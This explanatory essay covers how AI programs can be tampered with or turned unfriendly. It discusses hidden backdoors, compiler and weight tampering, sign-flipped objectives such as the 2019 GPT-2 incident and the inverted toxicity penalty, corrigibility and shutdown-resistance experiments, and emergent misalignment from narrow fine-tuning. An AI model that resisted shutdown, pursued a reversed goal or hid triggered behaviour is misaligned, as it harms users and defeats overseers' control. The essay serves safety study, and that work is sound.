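# Turning a friendly program into an unfriendly one: tampering, hidden functions and the limits of inspecting code

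## The question and the parts of a program

Tampering with an AI program means altering it, or something it depends on, so that it behaves in a way its makers did not intend. The alteration can be as small as one changed sign in the formula the program uses to score its own results, or it can be a whole hidden function that does nothing until someone supplies a particular input. Computer security specialists have dealt with tampering in ordinary software for decades. It matters to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, partly because it bears on a common reassurance about dangerous AI, that the people who build a system can look inside it and see what it is going to do.

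Users of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, argued over that reassurance in March 2012. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, by the pseudonymous user XiXiDu (2012), mainly argued against donating to the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on AI risk and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An AI bent on taking over the world would have to gather money, equipment and help unnoticed, and XiXiDu found this close to incoherent, writing, "Lying is no option if your algorithms are open to inspection." XiXiDu reasoned that an AI that improves itself must understand its own workings well enough to predict how the next version will act, or it could not be sure that the next version would keep its goals. Its makers could then make the same predictions. If nobody can make such predictions, the AI cannot make them either, and the self-improvement stalls.

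Another user, gwern, called this naive and gave three reasons. People can read a program's source code, the text that programmers write, and still not see that it is malicious; entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write such programs. The code may also fail to prove what a reader thinks it proves, and here gwern cited "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson's lecture on a compiler that adds code the source does not contain. Or the visible code may be a stub, left behind to look like an AI. gwern also asked why, if prediction is so easy, he could not predict his own chess program's next move. XiXiDu answered that the makers do not need to foresee each move, only to use whatever technique the AI uses on itself. That works if the makers have the technique and can apply it before the AI acts.

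A third user, asr, thought the two were talking past each other. The contest shows, asr granted, that people can read some software and still miss what it does, but a programmer who wants to be understood can write software that others can inspect reliably. Provably correct compilers and operating-system kernels were, asr thought, very close. The developers of a large AI would also have to design it for easy debugging, because otherwise they would never get it to work. When someone objected that the worry was about code the AI might write, asr replied that its supervisors could look at the data structures that hold its goals and plans, however obscure its code was. Another commenter agreed in principle but doubted this would work in practice, because large projects contain code that somebody wrote without thinking clearly two days before the deadline, with years-old notes promising to fix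 it later. After a serious failure, the commenter added, it is often easier to start again than to find the fault.

Both sides had in mind an AI with its goals in a labelled place. Most AI systems today are neural networks, which have no such place, so asr's best point is now much weaker. XiXiDu made another argument that does not depend on code. A plot for world domination takes many actions as well as a lot of hidden software, and people would notice the actions. The reply was that people might well notice, but only in the middle of a takeover, when it may be too late to stop it.

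The exchange runs together three questions: whether someone can change a friendly program into an unfriendly one, whether someone can hide a dangerous function in software that looks safe, and whether inspection can establish that a program contains no such function. An intruder who edits a file has changed the program even if the next person to open it sees the edit, and the original author can hide a dangerous function from the start without any intruder. One worked example is enough to show that either can happen. To show that a program contains nothing dangerous, an inspector has to cover every part of it and every input it may ever meet, so even a thousand searches that find nothing are not enough. XiXiDu needed this much larger claim, while gwern needed only examples. Those examples do not refute asr's point, because they show only that some code deceives its readers, not that all code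 must.

### What "friendly" meant

The term "Friendly AI" predates the argument. Yudkowsky (2001) used it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a paper for the Singularity Institute, to mean producing actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He meant outward behaviour, "a set of external behaviors that a human would roughly call 'friendly'". The term did not require any particular internal design, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship.

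Yudkowsky did not think a fixed list of permitted acts could capture friendly behaviour, because which act is friendly depends on the circumstances. He imagined a planet where two factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. A perfectly friendly traffic controller there would send cars to whichever side produced fewer accidents. He counted most cases in which an AI kills a human as unfriendly, but he allowed for extenuating circumstances and gave the comparison of a doctor who gives a terminally ill patient a lethal injection at the patient's informed request. An AI can also be unfriendly without hating anyone. Sceptics liked to describe an AI that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be unfriendly, and remarked that the story works only because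 everyone who hears it already knows that.

He was concerned with systems that might go far beyond human ability. In a more modest sense that also fits the software people use now, a friendly program is an AI program whose behaviour serves the people it exists to serve, and an unfriendly one works against them or disregards them.

If friendliness is a matter of behaviour, an inspector will not find it in any one part of the code. In black-box inspection, the inspector watches what the program does and learns how it behaves in the situations that come up. In white-box inspection, the inspector examines the code or the inner numbers and infers what the program would do in other situations. XiXiDu's confidence rested entirely on that inference being feasible.

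### On purpose or by mistake

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies the ways an AI could become dangerous by their cause and by whether they arise before or after deployment (the system's release into use).

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Someone acts on purpose | An insider alters the software, or someone supplies unsafe training data | A hacker flips a sign, and a system for curing cancer tries to maximise the number of cases |
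| Someone makes a mistake | The code has a bug, or the goal does not match human values | The system mishears an order, or a user gives a disastrous one |
| The surroundings | Developers obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
| The system itself | A self-improving system drifts away from its built-in rules | The system strips out its friendliness as a bias that reason does not require |

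Some of these are much more speculative than others. Yampolskiy's insider is ordinary, "a programmer, tester, even janitor" with the necessary access, while he includes the signal from space for completeness. He mainly argues that malice before or after deployment is the worst case and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can deliberately include every other kind of flaw. The paper is a classification and has no figures on how often any of this happens, so the ranking rests on that argument alone. He also concedes that the stages are not clear-cut, since dangerous properties can enter at both, and that one community may consider dangerous what another considers safe.

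The same change can belong in several cells of the table. A flipped sign may come from a hacker, a tired programmer or a cosmic ray, and the file looks the same afterwards. Mistakes can occur anywhere in a program, and ordinary use tends to expose them eventually, but an attacker can put a change where testers and reviewers are least likely to look. Concealment is therefore mostly a problem in the top row. Every row still matters to people who only want to know whether a program can turn unfriendly.

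### From source code to a running program

Suppose a small program controls a hospital pump. A nurse enters a dose in milligrams and the patient's body mass in kilograms, and the program refuses any dose above 0.2 milligrams per kilogram. For a 60-kilogram patient, the limit is 12 milligrams.

The programmer writes the rule as a line of source code that refuses any dose greater than 0.2 times the body mass. Other lines read the keypad and drive the motor, and the program probably includes some library code that strangers wrote. Anyone who can edit these files can change the program. Changing 0.2 to 2 raises the limit for the same patient to 120 milligrams. A reviewer who knows the right figure would catch that, but an attacker can be subtler. Underhanded code is source code written to look innocent to a reviewer while doing something malicious. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*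 (Wheeler, 2020) cites competitions in which developers have written such code and shown that it passes visual inspection.

A processor cannot run the source code that a programmer writes. A compiler, which is itself a program, translates that code into a file of instructions the processor can run, called the binary. Because only the binary runs, whoever controls the compiler has as much power over the pump as the programmer has. In a 1983 lecture, Thompson explained how to alter a compiler's binary so that it inserts a backdoor into a login program and leaves no trace in the source, as Cox (2023) recounts in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*. A backdoor is a concealed function that gives someone access, or makes a program misbehave, under conditions chosen by the person who planted it.

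An attacker can also leave the source code and the compiler alone and edit the binary. For a long time, few people would have noticed such an edit by reading the binary, since it usually lacks the names and comments that make source code legible. AI has begun to make binaries easier to examine, for defenders and attackers alike. Willison (2026) drew attention to a wave of people using AI to reconstruct readable source code from game binaries. Anyone who reads the reconstructed code, however, has to trust that it matches the original.

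Compiling is one step in the build, the process that turns source code and other files into the software people install. For the pump, a script might fetch the libraries, choose settings, run the compiler, bundle the binary with data files and put the package on a server. Someone could substitute a library, alter a setting, add a file or replace the finished package without changing the pump's own source code, so reading every line of that code would not reveal the tampering.

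When a nurse switches the pump on, the operating system copies the binary into memory and the processor carries out the instructions. If the figure 0.2 is in a settings file, an attacker can change it there without touching the binary. An update can replace the program overnight. Hardware can also fail without an attacker. Yampolskiy imagines an extreme case in which a system's friendliness depends on a single bit and a cosmic ray flips it, which he considers highly unlikely but not impossible.

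A change at any of these points may go unnoticed in daily use. Suppose the pump ignores its limit only for one eight-digit patient number. That number is the trigger, the input or circumstance that activates a backdoor. There are a hundred million such numbers, so a tester who tried a million at random would have about a one per cent chance of hitting it. White-box inspection does better only if the inspector looks at the file that contains the function. The inspector may have the source code while the function is in the compiler, the library or the binary.

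### The same pump with a neural network

Now let a neural network make the decision. A neural network is a program that multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the results and, in all but the smallest cases, repeats this through many layers. The stored numbers are the weights. Training sets them, by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit a collection of examples, and they determine how the network behaves. A network small enough for the pump could compute a single score,

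s = w₁ × dose + w₂ × body mass,

and refuse the dose whenever s is above zero. Suppose that training on past prescriptions arrives at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.2. For the patient of 60 kilograms, a dose of 10 milligrams gives s = 10 − 12 = −2, and the pump delivers it. A dose of 15 milligrams gives s = 15 − 12 = 3, and the pump refuses. This is the old rule exactly, but the figure 0.2 no longer appears in the source code, which consists of instructions to load the weights, multiply, add and compare with zero. Change w₂ to −2 in the weights file and the same 15 milligrams gives s = 15 − 120 = −105. The pump delivers the overdose, and every line of source code is as it was.

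Anyone can work out the rule on paper when a network has two weights, but a large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, has billions or more. The program that runs it can still be short. It turns the user's text into numbers, passes them through the layers, computes a score for each possible next word fragment, picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. The same program will run friendly or unfriendly weights. In a sense, gwern's worry about a stub has come true without anyone meaning to deceive, because the part of a modern AI that people can read like a text accounts for very little of what it does.

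Such a system has all the pump's weak points, because the short program also has source code, a compiler, a binary and a build. Someone can also plant examples in the training data, alter the objective (the measure of success used in training), or edit or replace the weights file while it is stored on a disk or being moved between machines. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights too, and developers do it so often for good reasons that a change in the weights is not in itself cause for alarm. The weights can also contain a backdoor triggered by a word or phrase, which a reviewer can't find by looking for a suspicious line of code.

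The trusted base of a conclusion about a program is everything that must be sound for the conclusion to hold. An inspector who reads the first pump's source code and concludes that it will never exceed 0.2 milligrams per kilogram is trusting the compiler, the libraries, the rest of the build, the operating system, the processor and the scale that weighed the patient. With a large network, the inspector must also trust that the running machine uses the weights that were examined, and that there is a sound method for inferring behaviour from billions of numbers. The provably correct compilers that asr hoped for would remove one large item from this list but add a smaller one, the proof checker, which verifies the proof.

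## Changing what a program aims at

If someone reverses the comparison in the hospital pump's rule, the pump refuses safe doses and accepts overdoses, but a nurse still has to enter an overdose before a patient comes to harm. A program that chooses the dose itself can do more harm. Suppose it forecasts what each possible dose would do to the patient, gives each forecast a score V and picks the dose with the highest score. A dose of 5 milligrams scores 3, 10 milligrams scores 8, and 60 milligrams, which would probably kill the patient, scores −90, so the program picks 10 milligrams. If someone puts a minus sign in front of V, the scores become −3, −8 and 90, and the program picks 60 milligrams.

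Nothing else in the program has to change. Its forecasts are as good as before, and the better they are, the more reliably the reversed program finds the most harmful dose on the list. An attacker would only need to know where the program computes its score, and would not need to know any medicine. A definition of the best outcome that is exact enough for a program to compute can usually be used to find the worst outcome too.

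A large neural network rarely has a single sign in its weights that could be flipped to reverse what it aims at. That sign is in the training code, where the objective determines which outputs become more likely, so this kind of reversal has to happen before or during training. One happened by accident at OpenAI in 2019. Fine-tuning can undo a finished model's safety training without reversing any sign.

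### The reward that changed sign

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Paid labelers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. The researchers used these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to give any continuation a score r reflecting people's preferences. They then trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

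Training on the score alone goes wrong, because the model finds strings of words that score well and mean nothing. One sample from such a run contains the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from normal text:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the passage and y the continuation. The model in training gives that continuation the probability π(y|x), the original model gives it ρ(y|x), and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. When the new model gives a high probability to a text that the original would almost never produce, the ratio is large and R falls. The average of the logarithm over the new model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, so the researchers call this term the KL penalty.

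A bug introduced during a refactor, a reorganisation of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged, flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty.

OpenAI never published the faulty code. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by the pseudonymous Jai and Writer, suggests that someone deleted one minus sign in code that the program used twice, once for the penalty and once for the total. The arithmetic fits this explanation. If L is the logarithm in the formula, the intended reward is r − βL. Reversing only the total gives −r + βL, which rewards the model for drifting. Reversing the penalty inside the total as well gives −(r + βL), or −r − βL. The penalty has changed sign twice, so it works as before, but r has changed sign only once and stays reversed.

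Some invented numbers, with β = 0.1, show the effect:

| Continuation | r | L | Intended: r − βL | Total reversed: −r + βL | Total and penalty reversed: −r − βL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and cheerful | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Fluent and offensive | −3 | 1 | −3.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 40 | −5 | 5 | −3 |

Cheerful prose scores highest under the intended reward, gibberish if only the total changes sign, and fluent offensive prose under the double flip. The general formula shows the same pattern. Ziegler and colleagues note that the best possible model under the intended reward gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y|x)·exp(r/β). The double flip changes this to ρ(y|x)·exp(−r/β), which keeps the factor ρ and, with it, the grammar and sense of ordinary prose.

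The labelers' instructions determined what kind of bad text the model wrote. The researchers had told them to rate sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations very low, even if they were cheerful. The flipped reward therefore favoured explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the passage. According to the video script, the labelers' low ratings made matters worse, because each one made the reward model more accurate about what people disliked. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They wrote that "the result was not gibberish but maximally bad output", and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) repeats the account for a wider audience. They suggested something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker stop the production line, so that any labeler could halt a training run.

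"Maximally bad" overstates the bug's effect. The model wrote about a sentence at a time, and its output was bad by the standard of one reward model. But the incident did show that an ordinary mistake can reverse what a system aims at while leaving its competence intact.

### A penalty inverted on purpose

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new drugs, later did something similar deliberately. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had asked it to speak about how people might misuse its technology. Sean Ekins, its chief executive, described the result in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a 2022 paper written with Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi. The company's software proposes molecules and scores them, normally rewarding predicted activity against a disease and penalising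 predicted toxicity. The team turned the penalty into a reward. According to the paper, the software produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold in less than six hours, running on the company's own server.

The number is easy to misread because the toxicity was only predicted, and a molecule designed on a computer still has to be made. Besides changing a sign, the team had to choose what kind of molecule to steer towards. Even so, the work was uncomfortably routine. Urbina told Scientific American in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, "It wasn't any different from something we had done before". The researchers withheld details, and the journal's editor and reviewers cut more. Ekins still asks in his slides whether they should have published at all.

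A drug company needs a model of toxicity to keep poisons out of its medicines, but the same model made the inversion so quick. This raises the question of whether a designer could leave the description of the worst outcomes out of a system altogether.

### Leaving the worst outcomes out

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, proposed that for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He calls an outcome hyperexistential if it is worse than an AGI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that an AGI's design should be far from any design that could cause such an outcome, where distance is roughly the number of things that have to go wrong to get from one design to the other.

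Suppose programmers could write down V, a function that captures human values exactly, and put it in an AGI. This design would be very close to a disastrous one, because changing a single sign would make the AGI maximise −V instead. It would also be open to extortion, because anyone who found the minimum of V would know the most effective threat to make against the AGI.

An apparent fix is to give the AGI the function U = V + W, where W is a decoy. W declares that the worst possible thing is a piece of paper bearing a certain meaningless string of characters. If a cosmic ray flips the sign of U, the AGI covers the universe with such paper, which is no worse than paperclips. An extortionist would threaten to print the paper too. (For the decoy to work, W has to get worse with every sheet, so that a reversed AGI does better by its own lights to spend its resources on paper than on suffering.)

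Yudkowsky thinks the fix fails because an AGI with this function would have a reason to remove W. The only reason anyone would print that string is that U singles it out. An AGI that wants to prevent the printing and can design its successor would see that the surest method is to leave W out of the successor's goal. That would remove the decoy and leave V unprotected. He considers a repair: choose a decoy event that nobody cares about but that would happen at least once anyway, so that deleting W would not prevent it. The designers would then have to weight W so that the AGI spends only a little effort on avoiding the event and does not neglect everything else.

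Anirandis, a LessWrong user who wrote about these problems in 2020, also pointed out that the decoy protects against a flip of the whole of U but not of V alone. If an error reverses only V, the goal becomes −V + W, and the AGI avoids the paper while pursuing the outcomes people dread. The GPT-2 bug was of this type, since it reversed one term of the reward but not the other.

Anirandis also quoted an idea from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that needs no decoy. Let U range from 0 to 1, and let X be some trivial feature of the world that the AI can easily set to 1 or −1. The goal is the product XU. An AI that maximises XU sets X to 1, an AI that minimises it sets X to −1, and both make U as large as they can. Reversing the goal's sign therefore leads to the same good world, apart from the trivial change in X. But an error inside U, such as a reversed term for pain, would still change which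 world scores highest.

Yudkowsky would prefer not to represent complete human values in an early AGI, especially the parts that identify what people dislike more than death. The AGI would instead carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects in general, except those its operators have approved. Because it would lack the information needed to work out which outcomes are worse than death, reversing its goal would not direct it toward one. He does not claim that this makes the system safe. He thinks anything powerful enough to save the world is close to something that would destroy it, and engineers can only try to prevent that error, much as they prevent a calculator from giving −34 as the sum of 17 and 17. He thinks designers can stay well away from fates worse than death, because these are a much smaller target.

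Two readers objected in comments beneath Arbital's copy of *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. One pointed out that an AGI which cannot tell death from something worse would have no basis for choosing between them if it had to bring about one or the other. For the same reason, it would not help a severely ill patient who begs to die. The other reader doubted that a system can learn what people value without learning what they dislike, since valuing is mostly comparing. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, the system has to compare that with being in pain.

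The second objection is harder to answer, and the GPT-2 incident supports it. The labelers picked only the best of four continuations and never ranked the worst, yet the reversed model could still find it using the reward model's scores. Yudkowsky allows for learning from examples if the people labelling them use one "bad" label for death and everything worse, but he warns that even then an error might recover the distinction. Using a single label also limits only what the system learns from the labels, not what a large language model has already learned from human writing, where descriptions of suffering are common.

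### How likely such a bug is

Anirandis had asked LessWrong whether the GPT-2 incident made a catastrophe of this kind a realistic possibility. One user put the probability near zero, because a reversed goal leads to the worst outcome only if the system contains a correct description of human values, can act on it, and has just one thing wrong. If the description is faulty, its opposite is merely strange, and such an AI would probably use people as raw material. Another user observed that many sign errors do not reverse anything. If a site sorts comments by score, reversing the sort puts the worst first, but making each upvote subtract a point moves comments without votes to the top, which is odd but harmless.

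Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put the chance at under one in a million that an AI system trained from scratch on the negative of its developers' objective, by accident, would kill everyone before anyone noticed. He said such a system usually fails to learn at all, as had happened many times when he made this mistake himself. If it does learn, its developers see the bad behaviour and turn it off, as OpenAI did, long before it can stop them. It also could not fake good behaviour during training, because deception is a skill that takes time to learn. Shah did not give an even lower figure mainly because he distrusts very small probabilities. He made an exception for a system that already knows a great deal about the world and is then given a goal as code that it interprets literally. A sign error there could be disastrous, but he doubted that anyone would build AI that way, and thought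 that if they did, getting the goal right would be the bigger problem.

Another participant first put the probability at about one in 3,000, then lowered it to about one in 30,000 after hearing Shah's argument. The estimate remained higher than his because Shah's assumptions might fail: an AI might learn faster than anyone expects, its developers might be negligent, or it might never go through a stage where it behaves badly but is still too weak to resist. A sign flip had already happened at a major company. The participant thought even one in a million was too high for an outcome this bad, given that an extra hour of reading the code might have caught the 2019 bug. Shah replied that nobody should act on an estimate chosen only because smaller ones feel uncomfortable. He expected sign errors to happen again without much effect on the world, and feared that campaigning about them would persuade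 machine-learning researchers that worries about AI are crazy.

The participants also disagreed about when the danger would come. Anirandis came to think that tests would catch a sign error during training and worried more about errors after release. In gwern's earlier example, a programmer changes the meaning of a true-or-false setting in a database without updating every program that reads it, and a system still learning from live data begins to work against its own target. Others answered that training is the dangerous period because the system learns most then, and because computing time is too expensive to stop the run whenever the staff go to bed. The reply to the argument that careful developers use checks was that every check sometimes fails, and that disasters happen when all of them fail at once.

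None of these figures is based on counted cases, and Shah's, which assumes a system that starts blank, does not quite fit the case that prompted it. GPT-2 had already learned to write before it was trained on the flipped reward, which is why it could write fluent bad text. Developers today also give a model broad knowledge before applying reinforcement learning, so his estimate does not carry over directly to current models either. His point that people would notice has held up better, but it depends on what they measure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this later stage of training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.50 while accuracy on separate test questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The cause was a badly designed reward, not a flipped sign. But a flipped reward could look just as healthy on a chart of the quantity being maximised in training, and only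 a separate measurement would expose it.

All of these estimates concern accidents, but a saboteur would choose the sign and when to change it. Attackers know that small edits can be useful. Someone once tried to plant a backdoor in Linux with what amounted to a one-character change.

### Protecting a goal against correcting it

An obvious defence is to make the program guard its own goal. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to do this even if they weren't designed to. A system that maximises V evaluates every plan by V, including a plan to let someone replace V with another goal. Under the new goal, it would later choose actions that score worse by V, or at best equally well, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

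The same reasoning applies to a bad goal, because goal protection preserves whatever goal the program has when the protection begins. The reversed dosing program gives 60 milligrams a score of 90 and 10 milligrams a score of −8. If an engineer removes the stray minus sign, the program will choose 10 milligrams from then on, a loss of 98 points by its current standard. If it could foresee the repair and act on that forecast, it would have the same reason to resist the engineer as the friendly version has to resist an intruder.

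In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues addressed the opposite requirement, which they called corrigibility. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes their definition of a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite its default incentives to resist. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) sets out their five requirements for a system with a shutdown button. The system should shut down when someone presses the button, not prevent anyone from pressing it, not cause anyone to press it, build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

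In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, so Armstrong proposed making it indifferent to whether the explosives go off. Suppose an AI expects a score of 100 if it keeps running and 0 if it is shut down. If its designers add exactly 100 to its score in the event of shutdown, it gains nothing by blocking the shutdown button. The compensation has to be exact, because with 120 the AI would try to get someone to press the button.

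Indifference removes an agent's motive to resist shutdown but gives it no motive to help. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) note that such an agent has no reason to maintain equipment it uses only during shutdown, to make sure the instructions it receives are correct, or to avoid building other agents that will not obey. Their alternative, causal indifference, evaluates the agent's plans as if someone else had set the instruction and the agent could not influence it. This gives the agent a reason to be ready for shutdown and to avoid building disobedient agents.

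Other researchers make the system uncertain about its goal, so that a person reaching for the off switch is evidence that shutting down serves the goal. *ARCHES* cites work showing that this too can fail if the designers specify the uncertainty badly. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the approach needs an AI that already tries to do what a person wants, which is an unsolved problem. It offers a conversion that applies to any goal. The converted goal meets four of the five conditions, and an extension addresses the one about building other agents.

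Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the conflict is as severe as this literature assumes. He argues that staying switched on can help a system with one goal without helping with everything it aims at, and that a system that also gives weight to people's wishes has a reason to obey. An urgent request to shut down is also evidence that something is wrong, since people seldom make one otherwise. Thorstad compares such a system to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting from the street but drops it when told to.

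The experiments he reviews gave mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, all from 2025, got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling the models to comply reduced this to 2 per cent or less in two of them, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later tested three leading models and found that the resistance disappeared when they explained how to comply. The resistance therefore looks more like confusion about instructions than a defence of goals, although nobody in these tests was trying to change a model's goals, and little was at stake.

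Thorstad also argues that the drawbacks of some remedies are too great. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, which removes one motive for resisting shutdown. In a game where agents collect coins and can press a button to play longer, these agents press it only about half the time, no matter how many more coins they could collect.

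A corrigible program is also easier to tamper with. Under Soares's definition, a change counts as a correction if the program's creators regard it as one. The same edit, such as removing a minus sign, can repair one program and sabotage another. An AI that is indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed is also indifferent to who presses it, so its owners need some other way to keep strangers away from the button.

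## Changing the weights of a trained model

The 2019 sign flip at OpenAI happened in the training code, which a finished language model no longer uses. Only the weights remain, and none of them contains a formula for V that someone could find and negate.

A tiny network is an exception. If someone changes the hospital pump's first weight from 1 to −1, a dose of 15 milligrams for the 60-kilogram patient gives s = −15 − 12 = −27. The score can no longer rise above zero, so the pump delivers every dose. In a large language model, a single weight usually has a small effect on answers about many subjects. Reversing its sign rarely makes a visible difference, and reversing the sign of every weight would almost certainly make the model write nonsense rather than give it the opposite aims.

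People can still make such a model unfriendly with little effort, because of the order in which it learned things. Developers first train it to predict an enormous amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, including how to do harm. A later, much shorter stage trains it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, but leaves that knowledge in place. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) points out that people who fine-tune a model for harmful ends often just remove its refusals rather than teach it anything new. An attacker can also edit the weights directly, or cause faults in the memory that holds them.

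### Emergent misalignment

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of downloadable text models specifically to disable their safeguards. These models help with harmful requests. In February 2025, researchers reported a model that gave harmful answers even to people who had asked for nothing harmful.

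In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), the later account in Nature, Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for help with a program, and the answer is code with a security hole, given without comment. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80 per cent of new tasks. But in reply to harmless questions unrelated to programming, it also said that AIs should enslave humans, gave dangerous or illegal advice, and praised Nazi ideology. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

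The researchers measured the effect by asking the models eight open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and for agreement with human values. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted those below 30 for agreement with human values as misaligned. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50 per cent for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

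Three comparisons narrowed down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not misbehave in this way, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models trained on the same insecure code did not either when the user in the examples had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching, so the flawed code was also not enough. Models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models still refused most openly harmful requests. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. Secretly adding a security hole to a beginner's program is malicious, unlike supplying one for a lesson.

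Another experiment used no code at all. The researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned models on the resulting 14,927 sequences with the instruction removed. Numbers such as 666 and 911 appeared often. The models trained on them gave misaligned answers too, mostly when a question had the same layout as the training data. In the same way, asking the insecure-code models to answer inside a Python template raised the rate in all of them, including some that had seemed unaffected. A safety test that asks only plain questions could therefore pass a model that misbehaves in a programmer's editor. (The researchers could also limit the misbehaviour to prompts that contained a trigger.)

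Safety training itself might cause the problem, by teaching a model what bad behaviour looks like, which fine-tuning then brings out. To test this, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder that had had no safety training. It also became misaligned, apparently more so, although they warn that its answers were hard to classify because many mixed code with text.

### Why it happens and how much it varies

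In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that training on insecure code strengthened a pattern of activity inside the model, which they called a "toxic persona". The pattern then appeared in answers on unrelated subjects. Their explanation was that narrow training brings out a bad character that the model learned from human writing.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, disagree. A model converts every prompt into a long list of internal numbers, which they treat as a point in space. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the test prompts closest to that centre tended to draw the most harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and training data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.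 Models that were only told to act evil showed no such pattern, which suggests that fine-tuning does not simply switch the model to an evil character.

Li and colleagues also rewrote training examples without changing their content. Bad advice had much less effect when they presented it as code, and changes of format reduced misalignment by about half on average. They then looked for a common direction for misalignment in the models' internal numbers. Models trained on medical and financial advice shared one, but a model trained on insecure code did not. Cancelling the insecure-code direction in the medical model made that model more misaligned. If that holds generally, defenders could not remove misalignment from every model by finding and cancelling a single direction.

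The distances predict where harmful answers will appear but do not explain why training on bad code produces malice and not just bad code. Another AI model assigned the harmfulness scores, and its ratings correlated with a human's at only 0.60.

Part of the effect may be ordinary forgetting, in which new training wears away the earlier safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. A misaligned model was also slightly more likely to answer a question badly if it had done so before its safety training. In most cases, the better a model learned the narrow task, the more it misbehaved elsewhere. The researchers tried several training schedules on one set of risky financial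 advice, and none clearly reduced misalignment while teaching the task equally well.

It may be hard to judge how easily the damage can be undone. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found that a few good examples cured a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

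The broadest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, on thirteen sets of data, and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They calculated the change in each behaviour as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

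where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it. A rise from 50 to 75 per cent gives Δ = 0.5, half of the possible increase. The averages ran from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be incompetence. The result for Qwen may have a technical cause, because the type of fine-tuning they used did not reach some parts of that model's unusual design.

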